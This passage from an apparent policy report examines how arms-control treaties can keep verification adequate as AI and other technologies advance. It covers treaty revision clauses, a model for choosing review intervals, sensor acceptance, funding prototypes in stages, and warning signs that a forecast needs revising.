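These clauses differ most in what happens when the parties disagree.

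| Clause | Example | Result if the parties cannot agree |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed duration | New START | All limits end |
| Review conference | NPT | The treaty continues unchanged |
| Consultation on new weapons | New START | The weapon stays outside the limits |
| Limits on new physical principles | ABM Treaty | Deployment stays banned |
| Definition by purpose | Chemical Weapons Convention | The ban applies, but routine monitoring may not |
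| New monitoring methods | Test-ban treaty | The old methods continue |
| Adjustable threshold | Montreal Protocol | A two-thirds majority decides |
| Trigger | 1936 naval treaty | The rule changes automatically |
| Technical body | Group of Scientific Experts | Research continues, but nothing binds the parties |

If talks deadlock, a state with a promising new weapon gains under a consultation clause but loses under the ABM Treaty's rule. Drafters who expect surprises should therefore first decide whether a new weapon is allowed while the parties disagree about it. A ban that defines weapons by their purpose, with a technical body to update the monitoring and a trigger for early review, would cover more forecasts than any of those clauses alone.

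### How often to review a verification system

The time between reviews should depend on how fast verification is likely to become inadequate, for instance because the chance of timely detection has fallen below an agreed level. If this happens at a constant yearly rate h, the chance that verification still works after t years is e^(−ht). To keep that chance at or above p until the next review, the interval can be at most

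T = −ln p ÷ h

With a rate of 3% a year and a target of 80%, T is 0.223 ÷ 0.03, or 7.4 years. If faster research triples the rate to 9%, T falls to about 2.5 years. The table assumes that the rate rises in proportion to the pace of research, which is probably too pessimistic where a violator must do slow physical work before using a new discovery.

| Pace of research | Yearly rate of failure | Interval for an 80% chance | Interval for a 90% chance |
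|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3% | 7.4 years | 3.5 years |
| 3 times normal | 9% | 2.5 years | 1.2 years |
| 5 times normal | 15% | 1.5 years | 8 months |
| 30 times normal | 90% | 3 months | 6 weeks |

The parties also need time to agree on repairs. If that takes two years, the review of a system with a 3% rate must start 5.4 years after the last repair to keep the system's 80% chance until the next repair is in place. At 9%, the review must start after about six months. A conference every few years would be too infrequent for that, so the parties would need a permanent body and some changes agreed in advance.

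If research keeps accelerating, the intervals between reviews should shrink during the treaty's life. If the rate starts at 3% and doubles every two years, the first review would be due after 3.7 years, the second 1.6 years later and the third one year after that.

Negotiators will seldom know the rate. If they think 3% and 9% are equally likely, they need to schedule the review after 3.8 years to keep an 80% chance that verification lasts until then. Averaging the intervals for the two rates, 7.4 and 2.5 years, would put the review at five years and reduce that chance to 75%.

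Frequent reviews also carry a risk, because each gives a dissatisfied government an occasion to leave. If every review has a 5% chance of ending the agreement, a 15-year treaty has a 90% chance of surviving two reviews and a 74% chance of surviving six. The parties can reduce this risk by letting technical experts handle most reviews and reserving political conferences for changes to the limits.

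### Acting early or late

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's development, governments can still shape it but know little about its effects. Later they know more, but many people depend on it and changing it is expensive.

In arms control, delay can also make an agreement much harder to verify. The United States began testing missiles with several independently aimed warheads in 1968. Each side could then have monitored a ban on such tests from outside the other's territory. After successful tests, a missile with one warhead looked much like a missile with several, and telling them apart required inspections that neither side would then accept. The SALT I agreements of 1972 did not limit these warheads because the United States wanted to keep its lead. The Soviet Union deployed its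 own a few years later.

Expected changes in power also affect the timing of agreements. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that a state that expects to become stronger loses by accepting terms that make it hard to leave. A country that thinks AI will soon put it ahead will therefore prefer to wait or insist on an easy exit, while a country that expects to fall behind will want a binding agreement now. Early agreement is easiest when neither side can tell who will gain.

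Early agreements have often come with weak verification. Wan and colleagues score verification from 0 to 100, giving 13.8 to the 1971 treaty that keeps nuclear weapons off the seabed, 17.4 to the Antarctic Treaty and 56.8 to New START. The two low-scoring treaties banned things that states were not yet doing, so violations would have been conspicuous and states had little reason to cheat. These treaties are a poor precedent for AI training, which companies already do on a huge scale, but a better one for weapons that exist only as designs.

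Governments can take some steps without choosing a date. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compare three ways to govern AI internationally: preventing its spread, verifying limits, and giving one international body a monopoly. They think it is too soon to tell which is most feasible, but identify policies that would be useful under all three. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, recommend steps governments could take now to make later limits on military AI more likely to succeed.

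### When better sensors discourage agreement

Better monitoring can make states less willing to sign arms-control agreements. Vaynman concludes this by extending the trade-off between transparency and security that she and Coe described earlier. She assesses a new technology partly by whether it lets a state watch a rival from outside, and partly by whether it helps the rival hide.

Her main addition is "demonstrable control", the inspected state's ability to limit what a device collects and confirm that the limit held. A human inspector offers only partial control, because nobody can stop inspectors from looking around or check what they remember. A fixed camera offers more, since the parties can set its resolution and field of view.

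| Technology | Watching from outside | Control over what inspectors learn | Hiding violations | Effect on agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small satellites | Much better | Rarely an issue | Mixed | More likely |
| Drones | Better, within limits | Worse | Little direct effect | More likely if used without the rival's consent, less likely as part of inspections |
| 3D printing | Mixed | Better, because it leaves digital records | Easier | Mixed |
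| AI | Faster but less reliable | Much worse | Easier | Less likely |

When inspections use AI, the inspected state has little control over what its rival learns, because it cannot tell what the rival's software might infer from apparently harmless data. To reassure it, the rival would have to reveal how the software works, which may be a military secret. Vaynman thinks cameras and human observation may remain the main tools of inspection because states understand what these can reveal.

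She is less pessimistic about AI's effect on agreements that need no inspections, because she expects AI to make them easier. If she is right, better AI would favour limits on things that states can see from space, such as launchers, over limits on warheads in storage.

Some of her evidence on AI is dated. She described AI systems as brittle in 2021, when small stickers could make image software misread a road sign. The secrecy problem may also have eased, because rivals can now start from capable models that anyone can download. But a shared model would not stop either side from later running its own, better software on the same data.

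Vaynman recommends that rivals build inspection tools together from the start, as American and Soviet scientists sometimes did. She also wants agreements to rely more on public evidence such as commercial satellite images, which a government can show to others without exposing its intelligence methods.

A forecast should include the chance that the other side accepts a sensor. If rejection means no monitoring, a sensor that detects 90% of violations but has a 30% chance of acceptance gives an overall detection rate of 27%. A cruder sensor that detects 60% but has a 70% chance of acceptance gives 42%.

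### Better detection or restrictions on technology

Governments can invest in detection or restrict the technologies that help violators hide. In Allison and Herzog's simulation, restriction worked better when AI advanced quickly. Their figures also imply that the two policies reinforce each other. Under fast AI, upgrading detection alone cuts the expected number of undetected attempts by 0.01, slowing AI to their medium rate cuts it by 0.14, and doing both cuts it by 0.27. The exact numbers deserve little trust, but the effect is plausible because slower concealment gives new detectors time to be useful.

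In 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommended both approaches for AI. On detection, it wants government and industry to build prototypes together, launch philanthropist-funded prize competitions, and coordinate the construction of a data centre whose work outsiders can fully verify. It also wants intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring AI computing without the other country's help. On restriction, it recommends tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment, partly to give the United States more time and leverage.

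Preserving a lead over China can conflict with preparing an agreement with it. Daley expects a US-Chinese agreement to appeal only if neither side thinks a small lead could become permanent, and export controls are meant to preserve a lead. The controls also encourage China to make its own chips, which would not appear in American sales records. IFP suggests using the official dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, but China might see those measures as another way to hold it back.

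Governments can usefully fund detection research in stages. Suppose a sensor network costs 100, brings benefits worth 200 if the sensor works, and has a 40% chance of working. Buying the whole network at once loses 20 on average. Spending 10 on a prototype first, and the other 90 only if the prototype succeeds, gains 34 on average. The same reasoning supports funding several cheap prototypes at once, particularly if they would fail for different reasons. For example, a meter and a satellite are a better pair than two kinds of image software.

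Prototypes also help where the main obstacle is political, since a rival can test a device before deciding whether to accept it. Waiting for a treaty before starting the research would add the whole development time to the negotiation.

### Whether to plan for the worst case

A missed violation can be so harmful that governments find it hard to ignore even unlikely dangers. Panda and McKeon point out that fear of a Soviet first strike never stopped influencing American planning, but they advise against designing verification around the worst case. The test-ban talks support this advice, because the United States based its demands for inspections on estimates that later proved far too pessimistic.

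However, Iraq's secret nuclear programme and the Soviet biological weapons programme were both larger than most outsiders had thought likely, and verification designed around what they expected would have missed them.

Planning only for the worst case and weighting cases by their probability produce very different review intervals. Suppose there is a 95% chance that verification fails at a rate of 3% a year, and a 5% chance that a breakthrough in concealment has raised the rate to 30%. Planning for the worst case would mean a review every nine months, while weighting the two cases would allow about six years between reviews. But if the bad case were true, verification would have only a 17% chance of lasting those six years.

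A negotiator can keep the six-year interval and add a right to call an early review when specified warning signs appear. This adds little burden if the breakthrough never happens. It fails if the breakthrough comes without warning, so intelligence agencies and technical staff still have to study the worst case, even though the inspection schedule is not based on it.

Panda and McKeon also stress definitions, which they call "really annoying (and critical)", and propose an exchange between verification experts. An early review would depend on such definitions, because without them the parties could argue for years about whether a warning sign had appeared.

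### Proposals to anticipate technology or slow it down

Several groups proposed in 2026 that governments act before dangerous technologies mature. In April, more than 100 experts discussed AI, nuclear weapons and biological weapons at Asilomar, California. The organisers then published *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026). Under the principles, AI developers would assess, before release, whether a new capability makes it easier to acquire or use these weapons, and would support stronger oversight as the risks rise. Arms Control Today's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) presents the initiative as a way for governments, companies and security experts to shape technology together before decisions made now limit the options available later.

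Companies have a central role because they often see a capability first. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's decision in April to restrict access to Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown security flaws. In *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering*, Sofi (2026) is less comfortable with that role and treats Anthropic's advertisement for a policy manager on chemical weapons and explosives as a symptom of an industry making its own arrangements outside existing treaties.

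Berke and colleagues also want to protect inspectors' AI models so that violators cannot use them to evade detection. This conflicts with Vaynman's advice to develop such tools jointly, because a rival that has helped build a detector knows how it works and can test ways to defeat it. Negotiators may have to share the equipment that operates on the other side's territory and keep their own analysis of public data secret.

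The principles are not binding, because the conference secretariat adopted them, not governments. Anticipation also depends on forecasts, and Fye and coworkers found that few long-range technology forecasts came true close to the predicted date. Favaro (2022), in *Strengthening the OSCE's Role in Strategic Stability*, warns that a treaty written around technical characteristics could be obsolete from the start. By then, negotiators at the United Nations had debated autonomous weapons for nearly a decade without agreeing on a definition. Favaro recommends starting with voluntary confidence-building measures, which can precede or partly replace treaties, and using war games and scenarios to explore how rivals might react. Her approach is sensible where no treaty is achievable, but voluntary measures give little evidence about a state that wants to cheat.

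Other proposals would slow the technology itself. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter on the pace of automated AI research. The letter states that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools (Fortune, 2026). The same month, Nobel laureates and other experts issued the narrower Rome Declaration, which calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI in nuclear weapons operations, according to *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026).

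Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024) contains a more literal speed limit, which would stop technology or the economy from ever growing more than about five times as fast as in 2023. In the table of review intervals, that cap would keep the interval at about a year and a half. Research at 30 times the normal pace, which the same document describes as possible, would shorten it to three months, and no treaty organisation could work that fast.

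A speed limit would need verification, which Forethought calls a big open problem. Inspectors can count chips, but they have no direct way to measure how fast technology is advancing. A uniform slowdown would delay both new detectors and new methods of concealment. It would still help verification, because negotiators and inspectorates work at much the same speed however fast research goes, so slower research would give them more time to put each new detector into use.

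IFP objects that "pacing" is a vague term and that slowing AI could delay cures and economic growth. IFP would instead specify which kinds of automated AI research carry severe risks and set thresholds for that research. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power to safety research or useful applications. AI could still advance much faster than today under such a rule. People with different forecasts could also agree on the policy, because those who expect no dangerous acceleration expect the rule never to apply.

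The deepest disagreement is over whether rivals would accept any limit. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. They add in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that outsiders could verify and audit the constraints. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) emphasise how much AI could amplify a state's power. Both sides have a point, because the more power AI could give a state, the more dangerous an unlimited race becomes, but cheating also becomes more tempting and verification has to meet a higher standard.

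### Signs that a forecast needs revising

The parties should choose their warning signs before the treaty begins, when neither knows which side a revision will favour. The thresholds below are illustrative.

| Warning sign | What it suggests | What to revise |
|---|---|---|
| A blind test finds a cheap way to halve a tool's detection rate | Concealment is ahead of that tool | The detection rate in use |
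| The computation needed for a given AI capability falls more than threefold in a year | Hidden training runs are shrinking | Thresholds and the number of inspections |
| Experts sharply reduce their estimate of the smallest plant that could make one bomb's material a year | Nuclear production is becoming less visible | The yearly chance of finding a secret plant |
| Repairs to a defeated tool take more than half the time between defeats | The tool is out of date most of the time | Funding for installation as well as research |
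| AI makes a physical sensor project more than 1.5 times as fast | AI is reducing experimental work | Arrival dates for new sensors |
| Inspectors adopt a new method under an existing treaty | Acceptance takes less time than expected | The deployment lag |
| A state cuts access or withdraws data | Better analysis may be discouraging openness | The chance of acceptance |
| A defector or an accident exposes a violation that monitors missed | The real detection rate is lower than the estimate | The whole forecast |

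One treaty produces too few failures to show quickly whether the risk has changed, but a forecaster can learn faster by following many similar monitoring methods. For example, a forecaster might follow ten independent methods for two years, initially considering yearly failure rates of 3% and 9% equally likely. The expected number of failures is 0.6 at the lower rate and 1.8 at the higher rate. If three methods fail, the probability of the higher rate rises from 50% to 89%, and the review interval should fall from 3.8 years to 2.7. If none fails, the probability drops to 23% and the interval can grow to 5.3 years.

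Indicators can also conflict. IFP notes that Anthropic's tests suggested a faster trend after its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Both could be right, because Anthropic's measurements cover one leading company and Epoch AI's cover the industry. For a treaty, the industry trend is a better guide to what an average violator could do, and the leading company's trend to what may become common in a year or two.

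Warning signs can produce false alarms. If each of the eight signs in the table had a 10% chance of appearing by accident in a given year, independently of the others, at least one would appear in 57% of years. Requiring two would reduce that to 19%. The parties could let technical staff reassess the forecast after any one sign and call a political review after two. An exposed violation should trigger a political review by itself, because it is direct evidence that the monitoring system failed.
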